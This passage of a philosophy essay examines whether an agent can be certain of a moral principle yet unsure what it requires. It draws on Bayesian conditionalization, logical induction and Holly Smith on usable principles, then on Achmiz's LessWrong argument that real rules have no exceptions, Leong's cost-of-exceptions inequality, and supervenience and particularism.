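- If somebody can quickly list an endless series of theorems that are hard to prove, the market eventually prices each one near 1 on its day in the list, often long before a proof appears.
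- If the late digits of π really are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

On this account, an agent can be certain of her principle and of the facts and still have a credence of 0.7 in the verdict for a long time, though not forever if the verdict is provable. In the meantime she can't choose her credence freely, whereas on Hacking's account she can. If her principle has forbidden every lie in a long run of similar ones, and she can see the pattern, then even before she has worked out the verdict on the next lie, she should expect the principle to forbid it.

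If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the framework goes beyond betting on what will be proved, since even an unprovable sentence can have a positive probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation still add up to 1. This suits principles that leave a case open. Suppose the householder's principles entail that she must either lie or refuse to answer, but do not determine which. If she prices the first duty at 20 cents and the second at 30, a trader can buy both for 50 cents when together they are worth at least a dollar. She can always remain unsure which is her duty, but in the long run her two credences have to add up to at least 1.

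It is uncertain how far this carries over to ethics. Logical induction needs a formal language and a procedure that can in principle list every theorem, and nobody has either for "do not undermine the basis of contract". Its guarantees also hold only eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes. This is one reason Garrabrant and colleagues call it a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account". Logical induction does at least show that doubt about what follows from fixed premises can obey strict rules without being doubt about the premises.

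### Whether such a principle can guide

A principle may seem useless to someone who cannot apply it. James Hudson rejected one form of utilitarianism, arguing that no one can be confident which act will produce the most good over the very long run. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that objections of this kind confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do.

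Bales also noticed that every principle gives an answer in one sense. Someone with no idea what her acts will cause can still derive the instruction "perform the act that would maximise utility" from utilitarianism, but she lacks what Bales called an "immediately helpful description" of that act. Aquinas's precept that one ought to act in accordance with reason leaves the man with the deposit in the same position.

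Holly Smith, in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, defines the ability to use a principle so that an agent has it only if there is an act that she knows how to perform, she believes that the act has the feature the principle requires, and these beliefs would lead her to a prescription if she wanted one. In her example, Sally and Molly both work under the principle that one should carry out one's job responsibilities, which include opening a safe. Sally can use the principle because she believes that opening the safe is part of her job and knows which finger movements will open it. Molly can't, because she has no idea what her responsibilities are. She believes, trivially, that carrying them out would be carrying them out, but she knows of no movement that would begin to carry them out.

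Smith calls this ability narrow because the beliefs may be false. For example, John mistakenly gives his wife an anniversary card a week early. He has used his principle in the narrow sense but not in the broad sense, which requires that the act he chooses actually conform to the principle. The same is true of the householder who lies to a constable he believes is a murderer.

A householder with credence 0.7 that her lie would save a life is worse off than John, because Smith's definition requires belief, not just a fairly high credence. Smith accepts that, as a result, most people cannot use standard moral principles most of the time. They can use substitutes, however. For example, someone who thinks it highly likely that opening the safe is her job cannot use "carry out your responsibilities", but she can use "do what is highly likely to carry out your responsibilities". Smith says that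 people who insist on usable principles should adopt something like the substitute, though she has also argued that one can keep the original principle and use the substitute as a guide for acting on it.

Either way, the agent now relies on a second principle, and being certain of the first does not make her certain of the second. The householder could be sure that one may lie only to save a life, yet unsure whether a 0.7 chance of saving one is enough. If she is still unsure when she knows all the probabilities, her doubt is about a general standard for acting in ignorance. A defender of the application view has to say either that she should be certain of this standard too, or that the view does not cover principles of this kind.

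An underivable principle is still of some help. Smith notes that a person unsure whether an act has the required feature can derive a conditional prescription to do the act if it has that feature. Molly knows she should ask her employer what her job is. The householder knows she should find out whether the stranger is a constable and need not find out whether he is rich. But if the householder has to answer at once, she cannot work out what to say from a conditional prescription.

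### What certainty costs

Bayesians usually hold that an agent should revise her credences by *conditionalization*. When she learns *E*, her new credence in *K* should equal her old credence in *K* given *E*, which is Cr(*K* and *E*) divided by Cr(*E*).

Let *K* now be "never lie", and let *E* be the fact that, after careful thought, the householder judges that she may lie to the pursuer. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that she would judge this if *K* were true, since people do make mistakes, and a 0.9 chance if it were false. If she starts with a credence of 0.95 in *K*, her new credence is

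(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

If she starts with a credence of 1, the second term in the denominator is 0 × 0.9, and the result is 1. The same would happen with other numbers, because an agent who gives no credence to "not *K*" also gives none to "not *K*, and *E*", so her credence in *K* stays at 1 whatever she learns. The table shows the effect of several such judgements in different cases, assuming they are independent given whether *K* is true.

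| Starting credence in *K* | After one judgement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One person's judgements often share a bias, so real credences should fall more slowly than this. But the gap between 0.999 and 1 is much larger than it looks, because three clear cases against a principle can lower a credence of 0.999 almost to even odds, while no number of cases can lower a credence of 1.

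The householder who is certain of her principle must treat each of these judgements as a mistake, and she may have to conclude that she is a poor judge of lies. If she is unsure of the facts, she can also explain the judgements by doubting her view of the facts. Suppose that her principle permits lies only to save a life, and that she has credence 0.9 that the stranger is a constable on a routine enquiry. A lie nevertheless seems permissible to her, and the chance of this impression is 0.1 if she may not lie and 0.9 if she may. If she is certain of her principle, her credence that he is a constable drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If instead her credence in the principle was 0.95, and its falsehood would mean that she may lie even to the constable, both credences fall, to about 0.79 for the principle and about 0.58 for the constable.

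The larger drop is reasonable if her impression came from something in the man's manner that she had not consciously noticed. If it came only from the case as she had described it to herself, it is no evidence about who he is, and she should not have used those probabilities. She then has to attribute the impression to her own bad judgement.

For this reason many Bayesians accept what the statistician Dennis Lindley called *Cromwell's law*, that a reasonable person avoids credences of 0 and 1 except in logical truths and falsehoods. Ross might claim this exception for his principles, since he thought them as necessary as mathematical axioms. But it is not always reasonable to have a credence of 1 in a necessary truth, as the digits of π show. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the law to logic, and allow extreme credence only in statements that somebody has proved or disproved. If self-evidence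 can replace proof, Ross may be certain of his principles, and the dispute is then about self-evidence rather than probability.

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls coined the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state in which a person's principles and her judgements about cases fit together, after she has adjusted each in light of the other. Someone with credence 1 in a principle can drop judgements that conflict with it and revise other principles she is less sure of, but no judgement about a case will lead her to revise that principle.

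She also cannot have become certain by this method. If a judgement that agrees with the principle is nine times as likely when the principle is true, one such judgement raises a credence of 0.95 to about 0.994 and a second raises it to about 0.9994, but no finite number of them raises it to 1. Conditionalization takes a credence from below 1 to exactly 1 only when the agent learns something that she had thought impossible if the principle were false, and a judgement that might be mistaken could agree with the principle even if the principle were false. So the certainty must come from somewhere else, such as Ross's insight into the nature of promising.

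How much this matters depends on the principle. "Never lie" conflicts with any case in which a lie seems right. Ross claims only that a promise always counts for something. The judgement that one should break a promise to help the victims of an accident is about as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, so it is not evidence against him. Only a judgement that some promise counts for nothing at all would be evidence against him, as the case of the violin string seemed to be. Because Ross is certain of so little, he gives up less of the method than Kant does and can still use cases to revise his views about how much a promise weighs.

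An agent who is certain of a principle could also change her mind without conditionalizing. Garber regards conditionalization as one rational way among others to change beliefs, and logical inductors can move away from a price of 1. The householder might stop being certain when she sees the sword. But she can't coherently plan to do so. Pettigrew cites David Lewis's proof that anyone who plans to revise by a different rule will accept bets, some before the evidence comes in and some after, that together are sure to lose money. If she already expects that some case would make her give up the principle, her credence in it should be below 1 now.

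### Certainty below credence 1

People who say they are certain of something seldom mean that they would bet everything they own on it to win a penny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a proposition's being certain from a person's being certain. It also lists several weak theories of certainty, including contextualism, on which certainty depends on the conversational context, and pragmatic encroachment, on which it depends on what is at stake.

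On the simplest weak reading, being certain means having a credence above some threshold, such as 0.99. An agent who is certain in this sense can still revise her principle, and in the table two strong counterexamples would leave her close to even odds. But if she is 0.99 sure of each of Ross's seven duties, her credence that all seven are genuine could be as low as 0.93. Her doubt about a verdict could then be partly doubt about her principles, and she would differ from most followers of the rival view only in being more confident.

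On another reading, certainty depends on the decision at hand. Smith suggests in passing that it may be legitimate to draw an unconditional prescription from a credence below 1 when little depends on it, but not when the stakes are very high. The householder could then treat her rule about lying as certain when a neighbour asks whether she liked the soup, but not when the pursuer arrives, which is when the application view matters most.

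In a better version, suggested by Garber's calculator, an agent gives her principle a credence of 1 for the purposes of one problem, reasons about what it requires, and acts. Between problems she can drop that assumption and consider whether the principle deserves such credence. This fits the thought that one should not revise one's ethics while an armed pursuer is waiting for an answer, and it lets her use reflective equilibrium afterwards. But she is not certain of the principle in any lasting sense. If her conclusion about the pursuer can count against the principle later, it was already evidence against the principle when she reached it, and she had only postponed weighing it.

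## The claim that real rules have no exceptions

If the householder lies to the pursuer and still thinks she was right to, her judgment counts against "do not lie" only if that was really her principle. She might say that she never held so strict a rule and had just not bothered to mention the obvious exception. In *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Said Achmiz (2019) argued that everyone who makes exceptions is in this position, because the rule they actually follow differs from the one they state and has no exceptions.

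Achmiz was replying to another LessWrong writer, Chris Leong. Leong had described someone with the rule "I won't eat any cookies" who comes across cookies said to be the best in the state. Eating one and then going back to the rule seems best, but someone who breaks a rule once may stop following it altogether.

### From exceptions to the real rule

The argument has three premises.

1. People regard some departures from their rules as legitimate and others as not. The dieter might eat one of the famous cookies with a clear conscience and be ashamed of eating a packet from the corner shop.
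2. Something sorts the legitimate departures from the others. Achmiz said that in his experience there is always some pattern, even when the person cannot put it into words.
3. The stated rule and this pattern together govern what the dieter does about cookies.

Achmiz concluded that the actual rule is the stated rule together with whatever decides its exceptions, so the actual rule has no exceptions. He called exceptions a fiction that lets people avoid admitting, to themselves or to others, what their rules are.

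Let *S*(*x*) be the stated rule's verdict in case *x*, and let *E* be the set of cases the agent would accept as exceptions. The real rule *R*(*x*) gives the same verdict as *S*(*x*) outside *E* and the opposite verdict inside it, so *R* matches every judgement she accepts.

This construction works for any set *E*, so the conclusion is less impressive than it sounds. If someone decided her exceptions by tossing a coin, *E* would contain the cases where it landed heads, but nobody would call the resulting function her rule. Achmiz meant something stronger. In the discussion below the post, he said that exceptions come from criteria one can understand, not from a black box. He supported this psychological claim only with his own experience and a few examples.

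It is also unclear what it means for a rule to "govern" conduct. One of Achmiz's examples was the American justice system, in which everyone officially has a right to a jury trial and equality before the law, but in practice courts are overloaded and money buys better lawyers. Achmiz called the social and economic forces behind these outcomes the real rules. Those forces explain what happens, whether or not anyone approves of them.

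He treated the dieter differently. He said an exception is legitimate if it comes from a competing goal that she endorses, and illegitimate if it comes from the craving that the rule was supposed to restrain. A rule that explained everything she ate would have to make exceptions for her cravings. So a person's real rule has to describe what she would accept on reflection, which may differ from what she does. If a householder lies out of terror and is ashamed of it, that doesn't show that her principle has an exception for terror.

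### Replacing the rule or rejecting the exception

Achmiz said that this description of rules would still be true if his advice about using them were bad. He advised discarding a rule as soon as one meets a legitimate exception, and replacing it with a rule that covers the new case. He argued that if the exception does not seem worth a new rule, it can't be very compelling, and one should keep following the old rule. He also favored simple rules, and recommended auditing them from time to time to check that they have not become too complicated and that one's standard for a legitimate exception has not become too lax.

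For the dieter, Achmiz suggested a replacement along the lines of "no cookies, unless eating these is a rare chance of an unusual experience that I don't expect to recur often". She is already using this rule. But as long as she thinks her rule is "no cookies", she will predict her own behaviour badly, and she can't examine an intuition she hasn't noticed. Once she puts it into words, she can accept, change or reject it.

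Achmiz's moral example is close to the householder's case. A man who believes that one must always tell the truth is sheltering an innocent person from a tyrannical government. When its agents come to the door and ask about the person, he lies. Achmiz said that this man has discovered that his real rule was more like "no lying, unless it's necessary to save a life", and that he should admit this and restate the rule. Or he may think about why the lie seemed justified, decide that it was not, keep the simple rule and tell the agents the truth, as Kant would have done.

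Achmiz gave an example in which people chose to reject the exception. In the online game World of Warcraft, groups of players fight monsters and share the equipment they win. One group used a points system that rewarded past contributions, but the equipment sometimes went to a player who would make less use of it than somebody else. The leaders began talking about legitimate exceptions, which alarmed the players. The leaders then asked what was causing the exceptions, and found that the group had two goals, fairness and winning. They announced that fairness came first and there would be no exceptions.

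One worry about the application view is that if every awkward verdict counts as a discovery about what a principle requires, no verdict could ever show the principle to be wrong. Being able to reject the exception answers part of this worry. According to Achmiz, the agent discovers a fact about her own mind. She still has to decide whether to keep the rule she has found, and she may give up either the rule or the verdict. But if she has yet to decide whether to keep the rule when she discovers it, she was not certain of it beforehand.

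The advice does not follow from the description. If the dieter's real rule always allowed the famous cookies, it had no exceptions before she restated it, and she can keep saying "no cookies" for short without changing it. *The Exception Principle*, a page in Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, gives nearly the opposite advice. Minsky thought that a rule that nearly always works is rarely worth changing, and that it is better to add a list of specific exceptions. Children who learn that penguins and ostriches can't fly should keep the rule that birds can fly.

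Achmiz could agree that the child's real rule is the rule about birds plus the list of exceptions. The disagreement is about whether to rewrite the short version, and the answer may depend on what the rule is for. Unlike a child learning about birds, a dieter has a motive to count more cookies as exceptions, so she has a reason to settle the wording in advance.

### Exceptions one should not expect

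Achmiz wrote that one should only follow rules with no exceptions, and explained in a footnote that he meant rules to which no legitimate exception will ever turn up. Asked for examples, he admitted that this was shorthand. Few rules will last a lifetime without revision. He meant that one should never *expect* to meet an exception, and he compared this to *conservation of expected evidence*, the theorem that a coherent agent's present credence equals the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

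Cr(*K*) = Cr(*E*) × Cr(*K* given *E*) + Cr(not *E*) × Cr(*K* given not *E*)

Here *E* is a possible piece of evidence. The householder's credence in "never lie" is 0.95. She gives a 0.14 chance to judging that she may lie, which would lower her credence to about 0.68, and a 0.86 chance to judging that she must not lie, which would raise it to about 0.994. The weighted average is still 0.95. If she expected her credence to fall on average, she should lower it now. Similarly, Achmiz thought that someone with a specific reason to expect exceptions to a rule should revise the rule now, because that reason is already part of their real rule.

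A commenter objected that anyone who thinks for long enough can find more and more exceptions, each less likely than the last. Someone might invent a healthy cookie, a doctor might prescribe cookies, or someone might order the dieter at gunpoint to eat a cookie. The dieter might learn that she is terminally ill or living in a simulation, or she might seriously offend a host by refusing. The commenter asked at what point she would have found the real rule.

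Achmiz answered the cases in several different ways:

- A healthy cookie is no threat to the purpose of the rule, in which "cookie" stands for sweets that are delicious and bad for you. The dieter has to read the rule like this anyway, or she could give up cookies and gorge on brownies. The prescribed cookies serve her health too.
- The gunman needs no special clause. Jewish law has a general principle, *pikuach nefesh*, which suspends almost every other rule when a life is in danger.
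- If she is dying or living in a simulation, she can drop the rule altogether.
- The offended host is a real difficulty, because her health conflicts with her friendships. She should decide beforehand which matters more. If she is going to eat the cookie, she can cut down on sugar that week, and if she is going to refuse, she can warn the host.

Only the last of these is a problem about exceptions in Achmiz's sense. His treatment of the healthy cookie fits the application view well, because he keeps the rule and settles the doubt by asking what the rule is for. In another LessWrong discussion, he made a similar point about the commandment often translated as "Thou shalt not kill", arguing that it forbids murder and that the Hebrew texts do not count killing in a legitimate battle as murder. Aquinas had defended the law against theft in the same way. But if murder just means unjust killing,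 someone can be certain that murder is wrong and still have no idea which killings are wrong.

The commenter also asked for a technical definition of "expect". Achmiz said that he could not give one but that the everyday sense was good enough, which is not true for some purposes. Suppose the householder can imagine 200 unusual kinds of case, and thinks that each has an independent 1% chance of being a legitimate exception to her rule about lying. She has no good reason to write any one of them into the rule. But the chance that at least one is an exception is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. She should therefore be only about 13% confident that the rule as stated has no exceptions, even if she has followed Achmiz's advice perfectly.

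### Judgement, summaries and purposes

Achmiz himself raised an objection, citing the blogger nostalgebraist, who recommended reserving a right to refuse to apply a rule when following it to the letter would be absurd or would help someone abuse it. For a person who does this, the actual rule is "these are the explicit rules, and I may also depart from them when my judgement tells me to". Achmiz conceded that spelling this out achieves very little, but he thought it helped somewhat because people who know that unexpected exceptions are possible can prepare for them and discuss them. He also thought that no other approach did better.

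He also claimed that nobody could reduce such judgement to a formula, because the person keeps the right to reject whatever the formula recommends. This doesn't quite follow. She can defy a prediction that she hears, but a formula that she never hears might predict all her choices, including the times she overrules other formulas. One commenter similarly argued that an explicit version of her judgement could include a right of override that she would never use. A better argument for Achmiz's claim is his remark that a person's criteria may change as she learns and grows, while remaining her own judgement. But in that case, there may be no single real rule for her to discover.

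A story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, retold by another commenter, illustrates such judgement. Scharre was leading an American patrol in Afghanistan when a girl of five or six came by with some goats and a radio, and reported the soldiers' position to insurgents. According to the commenter, the laws of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, because a person's actions determine whether she is a combatant. When the soldiers later discussed what they could have done differently, they considered detaining her or taking the radio. Nobody suggested shooting her or amending the rules to exempt children like her.

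Strictly, the soldiers made no exception to the laws of war, because they only refrained from doing something the laws permitted. But they also followed some further standard, which Achmiz would say was part of the real rule governing their conduct. That standard is hard to state. "Never shoot a child" might have been too simple for soldiers who also faced suicide bombings in which the attackers had forced young girls to wear the vests, as another commenter recalled from Iraq in 2008.

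Some readers thought Achmiz took rules too seriously. One said that rules are only defaults, or lossy summaries of what a person intends, and that a complete and consistent set would not fit into a human brain. This reader wrote that if exceptions are a fiction, it is because rules are too. Another replied that some best rule may exist even if nobody can compute it. If so, the best rule still need not be the one that explains the dieter's exceptions. If her rule is only a summary, an exception shows only that the summary, like any other, left something out.

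Another commenter suggested looking past the rule to the values it serves. The dieter would consider both the cookie and how eating it would affect her general policy, and she might or might not end up with a new explicit rule. Achmiz replied that, apart from the cases of irreducible judgement, this attitude is usually a way to avoid admitting what one's real rules are. Some people do use it that way, but a rule's purpose seems to be the main evidence anyone has about what the real rule contains. Achmiz had relied on the rule's purpose to deal with the healthy cookie, and the World of Warcraft leaders solved their problem by asking what their rule was for.

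### Being certain and stumped

The exchange most relevant to the application view began with physics. The Navier–Stokes equation, which describes how fluids flow, is compact but very hard to solve for most practical problems, so engineers use approximations. For example, they may treat air as incompressible, which works well at low speeds but fails for supersonic aircraft. A commenter pointed out that this failure is no reason to use the full equation every time. Astrophysicists likewise use Newton's law of gravity except when dealing with things like black holes, though they know relativity is the better theory.

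The commenter then applied this to ethics. A convinced utilitarian may be unable to work out which of her options has the most utility. She has not found an exception to utilitarianism, and she believes it as firmly as before. In practice she may follow an approximation such as "try not to kill anybody", until she is in a war or some other situation where it might fail.

Achmiz had no trouble with the approximations, because he had never said that a real rule must be simple, or that the stated rule and the criteria for exceptions are one thing. On his account, the physicists' real rule is relativity together with the criteria they use to decide when Newton's law is good enough. This defends his description of rules but supports his advice less, because the physicists keep a rule with known exceptions, as Minsky recommended, and this works well for them.

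Achmiz replied that his claim didn't cover the stumped utilitarian, because it was only about rules that tell a person precisely what to do. The dieter knows exactly what "don't eat cookies" requires and is tempted to do something else. Somebody who can't solve the Navier–Stokes equation has no answer and must decide some other way, which isn't the same as being tempted to break a rule. Achmiz concluded that a supposed rule that leaves a person without an answer isn't really a rule. He thought the same difficulty was fatal to utilitarianism, which he also rejected on other grounds.

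If Achmiz is right about this, the application view describes very few cases. When a rule has a clear verdict, the agent can doubt only the facts. When she knows the facts and still doesn't know what to do, she has no rule for the case, so she can't be certain of the rule and unsure how it applies.

But a principle can determine an answer that nobody knows. The definition of a prime number, for example, determines whether a thirty-digit number is prime even if nobody has checked. The principle of utility might likewise determine which act is right, even if, as Bales allowed, it is no use as a procedure for deciding. Achmiz may prefer not to call the principle of utility a rule, but a utilitarian can still be certain of it and unsure what it requires.

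His requirement also causes trouble for the rules he counts as real. Suppose someone offers the dieter the third-best cookies in the state. Her stated rule forbids them, but she has no clear feeling about whether they are exceptional enough. If a rule has to let her work out what to do, her real rule fails here, just as utilitarianism does. If it is enough that her unspoken criteria determine an answer she can't yet see, utilitarianism qualifies as a rule too. Achmiz could reply that the dieter's intuition usually produces an answer once the cookies are in front of her, whereas a utilitarian hardly ever finishes her calculations. That difference is real, but it doesn't help in the doubtful cases, where intuition has produced no answer.

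### Whether a doubtful exception is a doubt about the rule

Achmiz mentioned that the man who lies to the government's agents might also feel that they did not deserve honesty. He left this aside because saving a life was enough to explain the lie. The view that some people have no right to the truth is close to Constant's, and in other cases it leads to different verdicts than a rule about saving lives would.

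Suppose the householder has lied to the murderer and is now trying to work out what her real rule is. She knows all the facts of three cases. In the first, the murderer asks where her guest is. In the second, she can get medicine that will save her guest's life only by telling an honest pharmacist that she has lost her prescription, when she never had one. In the third, the murderer asks whether she admires his sword, and nothing depends on her answer. The table shows her credence in each of three candidates for the real rule, and whether that rule permits a lie in each case.

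| Candidate rule | Credence | Murderer asks about guest | Pharmacist asks for prescription | Murderer asks about sword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| Lie only if necessary to save a life | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie only to those with no right to the truth | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Credence that she may lie* | | *0.8* | *0.5* | *0.3* |

She is unsure whether to lie to the pharmacist because she is unsure which rule she holds. She has no doubt about the relevant facts, and she can easily work out what each candidate rule implies. If the criteria for exceptions are part of the rule, she is in doubt about the rule itself. She would then be mistaken to describe herself, as she naturally would, as certain that lying is wrong and unsure whether this is an exception, which is how defenders of the application view describe a rational agent.

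It is natural to count criteria that can be stated in general terms as part of the principle. A defender of the application view could reply that the principle is just "do not lie" and that the criteria belong to its application, like Constant's middle principles. But Kant seems right that middle principles can't make exceptions. If "do not lie" is an overall principle, a clause that permits some lies contradicts it. If it isn't, two people could agree on it and still disagree about most of the lies that matter, so they would share little more than the wording. Ross faced the same difficulty with general truths about how much duties weigh, and the natural solution is the same.

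Alternatively, the householder might be certain of her real rule without being able to state it. Native speakers of English know that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is wrong, though few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Perhaps she knows the rule about lying in the same way. This may explain her easy verdicts, but it does not make her certain of any of the three rules in the table. She can be certain only that she should follow her real rule, whatever it is, which helps her about as much as knowing that she should do whatever maximises utility. If Achmiz is right that she may reject her real rule once she sees it, she should not even be certain that she should follow it.

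These arguments do not affect doubts about an exception that are really doubts about the facts, such as whether the stranger is a murderer. They also do not affect Ross's prima facie duties, because an outweighed promise is not an exception to his principle about promises. Achmiz's claim is about rules that settle what to do. On Ross's view, the real rule in that sense would be all the duties together with the judgement that weighs them, and nobody could write that down. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could write every exception into a principle, and applying even a complete list might require judgement.

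### What an exception costs

Leong himself answered the cookie puzzle with a calculation. He wrote that it took him years to see the flaw in making one exception and then following the rule. That plan is best for someone who will always decide perfectly in the future, but anyone else has to account for the chance that the exception will lead him to give up the rule.

Let *g* be the gain from the exception, *V* the value of continuing to follow the rule, and *p* the amount by which the exception raises the chance of abandoning it. The exception is worth making only if

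*g* > *p* × *V*

Suppose the dieter values the cookie at 2 and the diet at 100. If eating the cookie adds 5 percentage points to the chance that she abandons the diet, the expected loss is 5, so she should refuse it. She should eat it only if the added risk is below 2 percentage points. Leong warned against telling oneself "I can make an exception without it becoming a habit", because the chance that it will is never exactly zero.

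He also offered a stricter test, because he thought people are so biased in favour of their future selves that it may be hopeless to estimate *p*. Under this test, one should make an exception only if it would be worth losing the habit altogether, which amounts to setting *p* at 1. The dieter would then refuse any exception worth less than 100, including one worth 60 that carried only a small risk.

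Achmiz's advice might change the calculation. If the dieter replaces her rule with one that allows the famous cookies, she can eat one without breaking a rule. If this cuts the added risk from 5 points to 1, the expected loss is 1 and the cookie is worth eating. But she may instead learn that she can change her rules whenever she wants something enough. If that raises the added risk to 10 points, the expected loss is 10, and she would have done better to break the old rule and feel guilty. The claim that real rules have no exceptions doesn't help her choose between these estimates.

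Leong replied to Achmiz that this way of thinking requires people to trust themselves not to keep inventing exceptions. Achmiz answered that the periodic audit is meant to catch this. How soon the audit must happen depends on how the risk grows. If the dieter's first revision adds 1 point of risk, the second 2 and the third 4, and each revision is worth 2 points to her, then the second only breaks even and the third is a mistake, so an audit after the fifth would be too late.

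She also has to judge a new rule by everything it allows. One reader proposed permitting only cookies they had never eaten before, and expected this to make no noticeable difference to the calories. But in a city full of bakeries, that rule could allow a new cookie every day. Another reader asks himself how often he would have an equally good excuse, and refuses the cookie if the excuse would come up often enough to make the rule useless.

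The readers' experience of such rules was mixed, and nobody had measured the effects they described. One repeats the post's title to himself when tempted, and another thought the nuisance of rewriting a rule would discourage people from breaking it. A third finds it easier to keep an intention to be "the kind of person who mostly" does something than to keep a strict rule. A fourth had noticed that people whose diets include the word "sometimes" tend to fail.

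*Just Make a New Rule!*, a later LessWrong essay, defends replacing a society's rules as problems come up. When the United States banned lead paint in 1978, manufacturers stopped making it. Some of them turned out to be using mercury, and a ban in 1991 stopped that too. The bans worked because the manufacturers had no interest in poisoning anybody. The dieter is in a worse position because she writes her own new rules and also wants the cookies.

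Achmiz could treat Leong's inequality as a criterion for legitimate exceptions, so that the dieter's real rule is "no cookies, unless *g* is greater than *p* × *V*". This is close to "no cookies unless the benefits outweigh the costs", which the commenter who listed the unlikely exceptions had mentioned as a possible answer. Achmiz replied that human beings can't decide case by case this way, and that he meant his advice to help people choose rules they could live by. But the inequality suits the application view rather well as an account of what makes an exception legitimate, because the dieter can be certain of it and unsure only of *p*, which is a fact about her own willpower.

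It suits the householder less well. Her *p* is the chance that lying to the pursuer will make her a less honest person, and with a life at stake she hardly needs to estimate it. She may instead doubt *V*, because the inequality treats a lie as bad only so far as it endangers her habit of honesty. If she thinks, as Ross did, that this lie also wrongs the man she tells it to, the inequality leaves out that wrong, and she has to decide whether her rule should include it.

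## Whether every exception can be written into a principle

Someone who wants a principle without exceptions can try to write every exception into it. The householder might start with "do not lie, except to save a life", add clauses for games of bluff and surprise parties, and continue until she had covered every case. The best reason to think she could finish is *supervenience*, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way.

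Suppose it is right for one woman to lie to a pursuer but wrong for another to lie to a visitor. If moral facts supervene on non-moral facts, the two cases must also differ in some non-moral way, perhaps in the listeners' intentions. There is then a function *f* from complete non-moral descriptions to verdicts, and it has no exceptions because any fact that might create one is already part of the description.

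Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe how a verdict on an act can change when some facts about it are missing. Someone learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges it right. Finally she learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again. This cannot happen with *f*, because a complete description leaves nothing to learn.

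### What supervenience leaves open

Even if *f* exists, it may be impossible for anyone to write down. If only ten yes-or-no features of a case matter, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases, and the householder could write *f* as a table with one row for each. With 300 features, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A short rule might summarise the table, but supervenience gives no reason to expect one.

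If some of the features are quantities, such as the probability that the pursuer will find the guest, the number of possible cases is infinite. There are then more functions from cases to verdicts than finite sentences, so no language can express most of them. The true function may be one of the few that a sentence can express, but showing this would take a further argument. Even if a sentence does express it, perhaps nobody knows which one.

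*Generalists* think that morality depends on principles, and *particularists* deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both agree that supervenience alone does not supply moral principles, and generalists who appeal to supervenience concede that they also need premises about language or knowledge.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's extra premise concerns how people learn words such as "right". People learn them from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. The three philosophers argued that this is possible only if right acts share some non-moral feature that learners can pick up. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that this feature may be complicated. Even if games share only a network of overlapping similarities, as Wittgenstein thought, every game might still have feature *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃.

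Jackson, Pettit and Smith also thought it a platitude that words apply because of how things are. If right acts had no non-moral pattern, it would be incredible that people consistently call exactly those acts right. People who argue about ethics seem to assume this too. For example, when someone opposes contraception because it is unnatural, they ask why that person doesn't also object to glasses.

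Tsu collects several replies:

- Nobody has produced the common feature, and if it is very complex, it is unclear how anyone could learn it.
- In the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than robins, which suggests that they had learned what a typical bird is like rather than what all birds share.
- The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions.
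- On a view that Tsu draws from John McDowell, people apply moral words alike because they share a way of life, whether or not the acts have anything in common.

Some of these are weak. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a good definition of jade, and Rosch's results are about how people recognise birds, not about what makes something a bird. The point about learning is stronger. In the example with ten features, someone who has learned the correct verdict in 100 cases still has 924 left to judge, and 2⁹²⁴ functions fit everything she has learned. She can go on correctly only if she tends to guess the right sort of pattern. This partly supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because a successful learner must be following some pattern. But she may be unable to state it, and it may give the wrong verdict in cases very unlike the ones she learned from.

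Philosophers may also be wrong to treat this as peculiar to morals. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain why evaluative words are hard to define in non-evaluative terms. If so, the householder's failure to finish her list doesn't show that morality is less governed by rules than other subjects.

### Factual and moral exceptions

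Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976) considers how to write exceptions into the right to life. If everyone has a right not to be killed, why people may kill an attacker in self-defence is puzzling. One solution is that the right was narrower all along. A *factual specification* narrows it in non-moral terms. For example, people might have a right not to be killed unless they are attacking somebody who can survive only by killing them. A *moral specification* makes it a right not to be killed unjustly.

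The factual specification may never be complete. The attacker might be defending himself against an attack the other person started. He might be sleepwalking, or holding a child in front of him. One has to think about the morality of each new case to decide whether it calls for another clause, so nobody can tell that the list is finished just by reading it.

A moral specification, such as the right not to be killed unjustly, needs no added exceptions, because an unjust killing is always wrong. But it doesn't determine which killings are unjust. If the victim of an attack wonders whether she may shoot her attacker, she can't find out from this right, because she has to know whether shooting him would be unjust before she can tell whether the right protects him.

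"Do not murder" is a moral specification if "murder" means unjust killing. A legal definition of murder, with its conditions about intention and self-defence, is more factual. It is much more informative, but it may also include a killing that was right or leave out one that was wrong. Like the moral version of "do not murder", "do not lie unless the lie is justified" can't be wrong about the hidden guest, because the householder can't apply it until she has decided whether her lie is justified.

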